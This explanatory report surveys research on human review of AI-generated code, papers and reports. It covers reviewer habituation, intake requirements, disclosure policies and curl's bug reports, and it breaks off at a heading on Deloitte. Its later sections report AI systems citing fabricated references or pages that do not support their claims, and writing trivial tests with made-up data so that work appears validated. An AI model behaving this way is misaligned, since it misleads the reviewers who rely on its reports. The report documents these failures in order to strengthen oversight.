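Some defects aren't visible in the part of the work that a reviewer reads. A new function can be correct, tidy and well tested but do the same job as an existing one, and a reviewer will notice the duplication only by knowing the rest of the project or searching it. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this duplication in pull requests from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code themselves. In 617 pull requests from one busy project, they compared each new function with every function already there,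 using a model that rates how similar two pieces of code are in meaning. They scored each pull request by its closest match, and the average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

This fits what developers report about AI-written code, but the score is biased upward for pull requests that add more functions, because each function is another chance of a close match. Huang and colleagues don't adjust for this, so agents would score higher simply by adding more functions per pull request.

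Huang and colleagues also used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments from a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests showed less anger and disgust than comments on people's, and were more often neutral. They suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. However, they did not check whether reviewers were milder about the pull requests with the most duplication. People may also have less reason to get annoyed with a machine.

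Reviewers also comment differently on agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Such instructions sound neutral whatever the reviewer thinks of the code, so the mild tone is poor evidence of how closely anyone looked.

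### Whether reviewers become more lenient

*Habituation* is a decline in a reviewer's scrutiny after repeated exposure to similar work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for it by following 400 people over time, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects. The reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues divided these into ten equal groups, from reviewers' earliest to their latest.

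| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The table compares the start and end of a fairly steady rise. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Because reviewers were writing less, the pull requests probably spent most of that extra time waiting in a queue.

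The main rival explanation is that the agents improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments is better explained by habituation, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as carefully as before. But better code could also reduce the number of comments, since many of them point out problems. A reviewer who inspects just as carefully but finds fewer problems will write fewer comments.

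Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that reviewers receive 1,000 pull requests, send back the ones in which they find a defect, and approve the rest:

| | Pull requests with a defect | Share of defects caught | Sent back | Defective but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 400 | 60% | 240 | 160 |
| Later, if the agents improved | 300 | 60% | 180 | 120 |
| Later, if the reviewers slackened | 400 | 45% | 180 | 220 |

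Approvals rise by the same amount in both of the later cases, and comments would fall by about the same amount, but false acceptances fall in one case and rise in the other. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how many defects there were to find, for instance by planting some. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

The typical size of a pull request stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't approving more simply because the changes had become smaller. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025 they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June their approval rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and agents were about ten points ahead. But the same pattern would appear if agents had improved and people hadn't. Part of the rise in agents' approval rate may also be a sensible correction,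 since most developers say they begin with less trust in AI-written changes.

Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had already done and hardly at all with the date. This is the best evidence that the reviewers themselves changed, because if better agents were the cause, approvals should rise with the date regardless of a reviewer's experience with agent work. But experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, which is little data for separating their effects. Some habituation seems likely to me on general grounds, but we can't tell from this study how much of the rise it explains.

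### How much of the work a person looks at

Approval rates leave out the pull requests that nobody reviewed. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects, and visible human participation in only 16%. Much of the 61% seems to reflect which projects the agents were working in, rather than developers accepting agents' work unchecked. In projects where the researchers could compare agent and human pull requests, 71% of the agent ones had a recorded review, against 65% of the human ones, and a person took part in about 30% of each. Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, though someone may have read it and approved it silently.

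Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend to habituation. In their collection of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. This could be consistent with the results of Yu and colleagues, although Agarwal and colleagues present the two as conflicting. They counted how many pull requests a person reviewed, while Yu and colleagues measured what people did when they reviewed one. Teams may have started to review more of the agents' work, but less thoroughly.

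The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human ones. If this developer counts as a reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work, but if the developer counts as the author, it gets less. This report treats the developer as the submitter. It is good that submitters check their work, but their checks are not independent review.

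The most detailed record of how volume affects review is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The firm as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

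The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These percentages suggest that people did less reviewing, but in absolute numbers they did more. For every 100 pull requests that used to arrive, about 310 now did:

| | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, out of about 310 |
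|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

By a rough conversion of the published percentages, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Most of this pattern seems to come from reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more work, though habituation could also produce silent approvals. Reviewers at the firm don't appear to have been especially lax with AI-written code. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

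### Whether more defects got through

He and colleagues also provide the best evidence that thinner review did not make quality collapse. The share of pull requests that the firm's developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. If reviewers had been letting through a lot of obviously broken code, at least one of these figures should have shown it.

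The merge rate is the least useful of these measures, because a team that reviews less strictly will merge more bad work along with the good. Reverts are better evidence, but they count only the problems that someone noticed and chose to undo. A duplicated function can sit in a project for years without anyone reverting it. Less reassuringly, the researchers estimate that developers' bug fixes grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 2.1-fold for new features and 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs that nobody previously had time for, or with new ones in AI-written code. The researchers had no records that would distinguish the two.

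Even if quality did hold up, that wouldn't show that thin human review is enough, because the firm introduced automated review at the same time, and this may have caught defects that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues have fairly strong evidence on output, because developers adopted AI tools at different times and the researchers could compare each one's change with that of colleagues in the same months. Their evidence on review is weaker because it follows one company over time, without comparing it to a similar company that kept its old review practices. The firm also put no limit on spending for AI coding tools and had many new projects, so other firms may find it harder to double output without a visible loss of quality.

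### What might help

The draft label is the only remedy these researchers discuss that has had a controlled test. In Atlassian's experiment, the label and a request for feedback made reviewers as willing to criticise the polished version as the unpolished one. The share who thought the document was highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%. Authors didn't lose credit for their work. With the label, 69% of reviewers thought they had put in a lot of effort, compared with 64% without it.

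Atlassian says that the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish, but it reports figures only for willingness to criticise and for how finished the draft seemed, with no detection rate for the labelled version. Someone can be willing to criticise a proposal and still not notice what is missing from it. The test also can't separate the effect of the label from that of the request. For now it seems sensible to use both on drafts, as they take almost no effort. They are less useful for a final submission, where "Early Draft" would be untrue, and people would probably stop noticing the label if every document carried it.

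Yu and colleagues propose three remedies for habituation, none of which they tested. A team could rotate its reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent pull requests, send long runs of approvals to a second person, or show reviewers their own approval rates next to data on later defects. Rotation makes sense if repetition is the cause of habituation. But it adds no reviewing time, so it would do little for a firm like the one He and colleagues studied. It could even make some defects harder to catch, because a reviewer new to a project is less likely to know that a function already exists.

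A team that audits runs of approvals has to decide how long a run must be to look suspicious, which depends on how much of the work deserves approval. If each pull request independently has a probability *a* of deserving approval, a careful reviewer will approve any given *n* in a row with probability *aⁿ*. When 70% deserve approval, ten approvals in a row should happen only about 3% of the time, so such a run is worth investigating. When 95% deserve it, ten in a row should happen about 60% of the time, and only a run of about 70 would be as unusual. Because a long run may only mean that the work was good, a second person also has to recheck some of the approved work. A reviewer who knows the rule can also break a run by raising a trivial objection.

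To handle the volume, He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go in without human approval, so that this doesn't depend on who is busy that week. Many of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected similarly want people to approve only the riskier changes and automated checks to handle the rest. Some open-source projects use rules on AI contributions to try to limit what reaches reviewers. All of these measures address the shortage of time more directly than rotation does, but none of the studies here compared teams that adopted such a policy with teams that didn't.

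## What to require before accepting work for review

A reviewer can decline to start until the submitter has supplied what the review needs. Rahman and colleagues use *reviewability* to mean how far a submission has the context, evidence, limited scope and accountable person that a reviewer needs. Reviewability is separate from correctness. A correct change can be hard to review if its author gives no reason for it. Authors can also make unfinished work easy to review by explaining what is missing.

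Some requirements make work easier to check, no matter who or what produced it, and are worth having even if an AI can meet them. Others are meant to keep careless submitters out. These work only if they are harder to meet for people who haven't checked their work than for people who have, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal.

### What reviewers ask for

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues gave 239 practitioners a list of conditions they might set before reviewing an AI-written pull request and a list of reasons they might postpone or skip the review.

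| Condition for starting a review | Chosen by | Reason to postpone or skip it | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks or tests pass | 66.5% | Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Clear description or intent | 56.9% | Very large change, not broken into parts | 51.0% |
| Evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% | New behaviour without tests | 51.0% |
| Explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% | Unfamiliar code without context or rationale | 46.4% |

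Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was. These answers are self-reported, and people may endorse an item on a list that they would never have thought of themselves. But respondents raised many of the same concerns in answer to open-ended questions, before they saw the lists.

Passing tests was the most common condition, but many reviewers wanted more. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for further explanation once it had passed its automated checks. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written change and 19.7% an AI-written one. The real gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and emphasised explanation more.

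### Limited scope and a stated purpose

If submissions are limited in size, honest submitters have to spend time splitting their work, and some work doesn't split well, such as renaming something across many files in a project. A generator can't fake small size, because the reviewer can see it. But it can split one bad change into ten small bad changes, so a limit on size does little to reduce the reviewer's total load unless the number of submissions is also limited. Splitting can also hide defects that appear only when the parts run together.

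An honest submitter can state the purpose of their work in a few minutes, but a generator can do it in seconds. Reviewers may reject vague statements, but specific ones are also easy to generate. Approval given before the work starts is harder to fake. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, told contributors that they sometimes receive thousand-line AI-generated changes with features nobody asked for, and that significant changes now need the team's approval in advance. An honest contributor has to wait for an answer but avoids building something the project doesn't want. The maintainers still have to read the proposals, which people can also generate in bulk, but a proposal is usually much shorter than the code.

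### Disclosure of AI use

Many projects ask contributors to say whether they used AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined the 1,000 most-starred active GitHub repositories. They searched contribution guidelines for AI-related terms, read the 158 that matched, and looked for separate policy files. They found rules on AI contributions in 118 repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted work and 22% discouraged it. Human oversight of the contribution was required by 74%, and disclosure by 51%. The disclosure figure is slightly too high because it includes Electron, whose maintainers only "encourage" disclosure.

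In a larger follow-up with similar results, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies from the 2,000 most popular repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 48.8% required disclosure, 4.6% explicitly did not require it, and the rest gave no guidance. Projects also disagree about what to disclose, so a contributor who follows one project's rules can break another's. Among 122 specific requirements, 46% were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 33% for the tool's name and 13% for the extent of its use. The maintainers of the Linux kernel recently stopped asking for model names because they didn't want to advertise proprietary software.

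Disclosing AI use takes one sentence, but it may make a reviewer trust an honest submitter less. Someone who doesn't disclose it avoids this, and detectors are too unreliable to expose them. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, promise not to penalize contributors for using AI, but reject pull requests that they suspect of undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to disclose, but the maintainers may guess wrong and reject an honest person's work.

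Rahman and colleagues call disclosure alone too weak, which seems right. Disclosure still helps reviewers decide where to look if it describes the extent of AI use, because they should ask different questions about an analysis that a model wrote than about one whose grammar it corrected. Hora and Robbes found that several projects have rules that apply only to "significant" or "meaningful" use, which leaves contributors to decide what qualifies.

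### Evidence of validation

Of all the requirements, evidence of validation is the hardest to fake. A submitter who has tested the work only has to attach the results, while one who hasn't may need hours to produce them. But AI can also write tests, and a pasted log may be fabricated. One respondent told Rahman and colleagues that AI produces huge numbers of tests that often use made-up data or confirm only what is true by definition.

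Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking for evidence they can rerun, such as a test that fails without the change and passes with it. The evidence should also fit the kind of work. When Rahman and colleagues asked for new team rules, a third of the 171 usable answers included this. For a database change, one respondent wanted the system's plan for running the query, the size of the test table and instructions for undoing the change. For a market forecast, reviewers might ask for the data file and a comparison with past outcomes. Such lists take time to write, and a long one would be excessive for a corrected typo.

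### A person who can answer questions

Of the policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 43.4% hold the contributor responsible for the submission, and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the work. Anyone can easily put their name to work or claim to understand it, so these requirements have force only if reviewers ask questions and contributors face some consequence for failing to answer.

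Contributors can also use AI to generate their answers. Perhaps for this reason, 27.8% of the policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, about twice as many as allow it there. Reviewers can't reliably enforce such a ban on written replies, and the ban hurts people who work in a second language. The maintainers of Directus, a data-management project, allow contributors to use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

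Reviewers may learn more from questions whose answers they can check, such as "What does this function return for an empty file?", than from "Do you understand this function?", which is easy to answer with a yes. If the submitter gets the right answer from a generator, the reviewer still learns something about the work, though nothing about the submitter. Questions about the submitter's decisions reveal more about the person, particularly in a live conversation, where there is no time to consult a model. Ten minutes of conversation is a small burden for a colleague but a larger one for a volunteer in another time zone, and some people who know their work well explain it badly under pressure.

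Journal referees usually can't question an author directly. *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, advises a suspicious referee to pause, remember that they may be wrong, and send the editor a few suspect passages with reasons. It also warns that uploading the manuscript to a detector may breach confidentiality. One professor wrote in that after 20 minutes they were certain a paper was mostly AI-written, but the editor wasn't convinced, so the professor had to write comments on a paper they thought its author had not written. A journal that asked authors a few questions before sending papers out would at least have their answers to consider in such a dispute.

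### A record of how the work was made

Rahman and colleagues suggest that submitters supply a record of what they generated, what they revised by hand, what tests they ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the result. Software can collect much of this automatically, and an honest submitter then has little extra work to do. Reconstructing the record afterwards is tedious, and a full log may contain confidential material.

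A generator can write a convincing history for work that nobody examined. Timestamps and test results are better evidence if they come from a system that the submitter doesn't control. The maintainers of Plate, a text-editing project that welcomes AI-written code, ask for prompts or session logs where possible. A session log can be far longer than the work, so reviewers will probably open it only when they suspect a particular part of the work.

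Rules about effort are the hardest to verify. LessWrong, a discussion forum, adopted a policy (since updated) that told established users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing, or half an hour on a 1,500-word post. This is reasonable advice for writers, but readers can't tell whether a writer followed it.

### curl's vulnerability reports

Problems with incoming work can change quickly, as they did for curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. The project used to run a *bug bounty*, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Its maintainers can't safely ignore a report that sounds plausible, so worthless ones take up a lot of their time. Project lead Daniel Stenberg was already complaining about AI-generated junk reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), and they became more frequent after that.

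curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg said the project had to slow the flow of reports "in order not to drown", according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Banning AI would have excluded such reports, while ending the payments only removed a reason to submit guesses.

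The project had also left HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, for GitHub, but it returned in March because GitHub was not good enough. The reports were different from then on. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written that April, Stenberg announced that the junk had ended and a period of more and better reports had begun. But he also wrote that almost every security report now involves AI to some degree.

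Stenberg credits better tools for the improvement, not the end of the bounty. When a reader asked what he had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him as saying that better tools were the main reason, and reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js had seen the same shift. The end of curl's bounty can't explain the improvement at those other projects. But curl changed its payments and its platform at about the time the tools improved, so ending the bounty may have helped curl a little.

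Better reports have not reduced the work of reviewing them. According to a published summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15–16% of reports turn out to be real vulnerabilities, and the volume of reports has doubled again. At 15%, someone who used to read 100 reports now reads 200 and confirms 30 vulnerabilities, but the other 170 also need to be assessed. The summary also says that curl may publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project. Requirements that keep out worthless reports do little to reduce this workload, because most of the remaining reports are worth reading.

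A team should therefore expect to revise its requirements as generators change. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised about half.

### A short brief and a long appendix

In *Ignore the Writing*, Vassilis Kostakos (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argues that reviewers should stop judging a paper's prose because its quality no longer separates good research from bad. Under this proposal, authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length containing the procedures, data, analyses, related work and references. AI models would check the appendix by recomputing statistics and rerunning code, then give reviewers a checklist of the results. Human reviewers would judge only the brief, asking whether the work is worth pursuing, whether the approach is convincing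 and whether the likely gains justify the effort.

Machine-learning conferences already combine page limits with unlimited appendices, yet Kostakos concedes that their reviewing crisis may be worse than anyone else's. He attributes this to their shortening the text without changing what reviewers do with it.

Kostakos thinks the most serious objection is that reviewers would reward an exciting pitch and ignore the methods. He replies that a paper must also pass the machine check, and that rerunning an analysis is a stronger test than having a tired reviewer skim the methods section. This is convincing for calculation errors but less so for design errors, because an analysis of a badly chosen sample will still run. A reviewer might notice the problem when asked whether the approach is convincing, but only if the brief describes how the author chose the sample.

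Another objection is that "worthwhile" is subjective. Kostakos agrees, but says reviewers already present their tastes as judgments of soundness, and authors could contest these tastes if reviewers stated them openly. He expects some reviewers to hand the brief to a model, as they probably do now with full papers, but thinks more would answer for themselves if they had only a short text and a few questions. For scholarship that depends on its prose, he would put the complete essay in the appendix and have the brief explain why the essay matters. It isn't clear what the machine check would do there, since an essay has no statistics to recompute.

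The brief is also persuasive writing, which generators do well. Even reviewers who ignore its style could be swayed by claims of importance that a model made up. The appendix would burden honest authors most when their data are confidential or their analysis is hard to automate. Kostakos calls his proposal a provocation and leaves open how many people would judge each brief, how they would agree on what is worthwhile and who would audit the verifying models. Nobody has yet compared the proposal with ordinary review.

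### When requirements become targets

Any requirement gives submitters something to aim at. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, develops this objection for AI tools that screen research papers. She examined 23 papers that proposed signs of research quality for machines to detect. She accepts *integrity filtering*, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its references exist and that its data and code reproduce its results. She objects to *epistemic filtering*, which ranks or rejects papers by supposed signs of good science, unless the designers explain what those signs show and under what assumptions.

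Hullman argues, in part, that these marks are not reliable enough signs that a claim is true. A machine-learning result can replicate every time because test data leaked into the training data. Some researchers run an analysis in many defensible ways and report how often the result holds. A result that holds in 80% of the versions does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true, because nobody drew the versions at random from a defined population. Hullman also used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much statistical significance and an exact replication would help a reviewer. Neither helped in deciding whether an effect ran in the reported direction, but both helped in judging how strong it was relative to the noise.

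The other part is that if reviewers reward what they can observe, authors move effort towards it and away from things that are harder to see, like better theory. Requiring researchers to publish their analysis plan before collecting data favours questions that are easy to specify in advance and penalises exploratory work. Hullman doesn't think leaving the final decision to people solves this. If the designers of a check can't say what its result means, a reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to work it out.

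Her paper predates Kostakos's by several months. Most of the checks he would give to machines are integrity checks, which she supports. Her objection would apply if venues began to rank papers by how many checklist items they passed. For the same reason, intake requirements are safer as minimum conditions for starting a review than as points towards acceptance.

Hullman asks designers to write down what a signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it informs, when it fails and how authors will adapt to it. A team could do this for its own rules. For example, passing tests indicate that code works in the cases tested, and the team uses them to decide whether to begin a review. This signal fails when the tests omit important cases, and submitters will adapt to it by generating many trivial tests. A team that has written this down is less likely to treat a large number of passing tests as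 evidence of quality.

### Fees, limits and newcomers

Reviewers can also restrict who submits and how often. Hullman's blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) reports that the machine-learning journal TMLR will limit submissions per author, after the time it took to receive 500 submissions fell from about 60 days to 19. The maintainers of Kilo Code, a coding tool, ask contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once. Such limits make prolific submitters choose which work to send and hardly affect a newcomer with one good idea. Their main weakness is that people can get around them by opening several accounts, though this is harder where submitters have to prove who they are.

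None of the ten kinds of countermeasure that Hora and colleagues found is an entry fee, but a fee could work in principle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance is worth $100 to a submitter and that reviewers accept 60% of sound work and 20% of unsound work. The expected gain from submitting is the chance of acceptance times $100, minus the expected payment:

| Submitter | No fee | $30 fee | $30 deposit, returned on acceptance |
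|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work, 60% chance of acceptance | $60 | $30 | $48 |
| Unsound work, 20% chance | $20 | −$10 | −$4 |
| Newcomer with sound work who expects a 25% chance | $25 | −$5 | $2.50 |

The fee and the deposit both deter unsound work, even though everyone faces the same charge, because reviewers reject unsound work more often. If they accepted 45% of sound work and 35% of unsound work, a $30 fee would deter neither. So a fee adds to the effect of accurate review but can't replace it. The fee also keeps out the newcomer, who doesn't know that her work is as good as anyone's. A deposit is less of a barrier for her if she has $30 to spare. Either charge would drive away a volunteer who gains almost nothing from fixing an error in a manual, while someone chasing a large reward would still pay. Ending a bounty, as curl did, instead mainly deters people who submit for the money.

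Filtering by reputation takes reviewers the least effort, but it is hardest on newcomers. The maintainers of Mypy, which checks Python programs for errors, close pull requests from new contributors if the work is mostly AI-generated with little human input. PocketBase's maintainers temporarily let only existing collaborators open pull requests to the database project, though others could still suggest fixes. LessWrong's policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established contributors have more to lose by submitting bad work, but newcomers can't build a record until someone reviews their first submission.

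Some newcomers presumably become regular contributors, so a project that turns them all away will eventually have fewer reviewers. The immediate loss may look small, because occasional contributors supply few of the changes. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and others in which they made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but supplied under 2% of the changes. Rahman and colleagues also cite a sign that newcomers already find it harder to get in. A study of 294 repositories by Afroz and others estimates that one-time contributors' merge rate fell 18% below what it would otherwise have been, though either stricter gatekeeping or worse submissions could explain the drop.

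Reviewers can instead judge how newcomers behave in the current review. When Rahman and colleagues asked what made a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, 82.4% of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. If a newcomer seemed to be submitting AI output and moving on, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the work before they reviewed it, and 12.6% would close work that looked like unmodified AI output.

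Projects' written rules are harsher. Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted, 91 were to close pull requests with little or no review and 39 were to ban or block people. Rahman and colleagues suggest that overloaded projects may need stricter rules than individual reviewers would choose, or that respondents wanted to appear fair. They argue that strict handling can be fair if the submitter learns what is missing and can resubmit with it. A reviewer can do this with a standard reply that names the missing item and offers to reopen the submission. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, instead put people who submit bad AI work on a public list that blocks their future contributions and that other projects can use. This saves more time, but if they misjudge a beginner, other projects may also block that person.

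## Checking sources, numbers and records

Once a submission meets the conditions for review, someone has to check whether its claims are true. An *artifact check* compares a claim with the thing it refers to, such as a cited source, a data file, a log or a recomputed figure. The result depends only on whether the two match, so the check works equally well on polished and clumsy text.

The reviewer starts by listing the claims that something outside the work could contradict. Suppose a consultant writes that absence fell by 12% after a company changed its rota, as Harris found elsewhere in 2021. The reviewer opens the absence records to check the 12% fall, looks up the date of the rota change to check that it came before the fall, and reads Harris's article to check that it reports a similar effect. A long report can contain hundreds of such claims, so reviewers often can check only a sample.

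Reviewers should find each item by a route that the generator did not supply, because a generator can produce a link or a table as easily as the claim it accompanies. In this example, they would search a library catalogue for the article instead of clicking the consultant's link, and ask the payroll office for the absence records instead of using the attached spreadsheet. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a published paper in which a citation to an invented journal article linked to a real paper on another subject. A reviewer who clicked the link and saw a research paper might have checked no further.

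### What a citation check has to establish

A reviewer can check whether a cited source exists, whether the work describes it correctly, and whether it supports the claim. An accurate citation can still fail the last check. Suppose a report states that a training scheme cut workplace accidents by 30% and cites an evaluation. The evaluation exists, the report gives its authors and date correctly, and it contains the 30% figure. But that figure refers to minor accidents at one factory, which replaced its machines in the same year, so the evaluation does not support the report's claim.

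Software can look up a title in a database within seconds, which is usually enough to establish that a source exists. It can also check the authors and year against the entry. To find out whether the source supports the report's claim, someone has to read the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

### Fabricated references in papers and court filings

Sakai and colleagues searched all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software extracted about 740,000 references, kept those that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and looked for matching titles in four databases. It measured the match as follows:

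similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

If no title scored at least 0.9, the software flagged the reference. A 60-character title could therefore differ by six characters and still pass.

The software flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed a fabricated reference in 295, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms. Many came from errors in reading the PDF files. About 5% of papers with only one flagged reference contained a fabricated one, compared with 61% of papers with four. Lookup can therefore help reviewers decide which references to open, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

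Researchers found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, including 3.7% of the papers at EMNLP 2025. The true numbers are probably higher, because they checked only some kinds of reference and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They warn that a fabricated reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper, because authors may have copied it from a search engine or a reference manager.

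Fabricated references appear in other fields too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports them in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It also describes more than 50 fabrications in submissions to ICLR 2026, including some submissions that reviewers had scored 8 out of 10. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identifies 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference gave a real paper's title and venue but listed prominent researchers who had not written it, so a search for the title alone would not have revealed the fabrication.

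The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions, about 90% from 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, according to the company blog Vaquill. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking filings more carefully. The database also doesn't measure the error rate, because it leaves out filings without invented material.

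Charlotin lists fabricated material separately from real material that a party misrepresented. His entry for a Maryland case decided in January 2026 has two fabricated items and four misrepresented ones. A lookup could have exposed the fabricated items, but someone would have had to read the other four. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule under which filings must include verification that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could meet the literal terms of that rule by correctly citing a real judgment that decided a different point.

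### Real sources that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often AI-written research reports cite sources that back them up. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and had the models search the web and write reports with links. For each cited statement, they recorded whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the statement. Four of the models illustrate the pattern:

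| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These percentages may make the models look worse than they are. A language model judged whether each statement was supported, and it failed any statement it was uncertain about. The software also assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, although a human reader might have applied it only to the last one. But even if half of GPT-5.4's failures came from the method, about a quarter of its cited statements would still lack support. Newer models have replaced all the models tested and may do better.

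When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic more than 92% of the time. A reviewer should therefore not take a long list of working links as evidence of careful research.

A broken link may lead to a page that disappeared after the author read it, or to one that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two by searching the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across ten models, 5–18% of links did not open, and 3–13% had no archived copy and had probably never existed, though some of those pages may simply not have been archived. When Rao and colleagues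 gave three models a tool for testing their own links, under 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed as broken. Paywalls, blocked requests and similar obstacles left the status of another 10–20% unclear, depending on the model, though most of these seem to have been live pages.

A reviewer who reads the sources can score how well they support each claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Keeping the count for each score is better than keeping only the average, because reports with different numbers of unsupported claims can have the same average. For example, a report with six fully supported claims, three partially supported and one unsupported averages 0.5. A report with seven fully supported claims, one partially supported and two unsupported also averages 0.5, although it has twice as many unsupported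 claims.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

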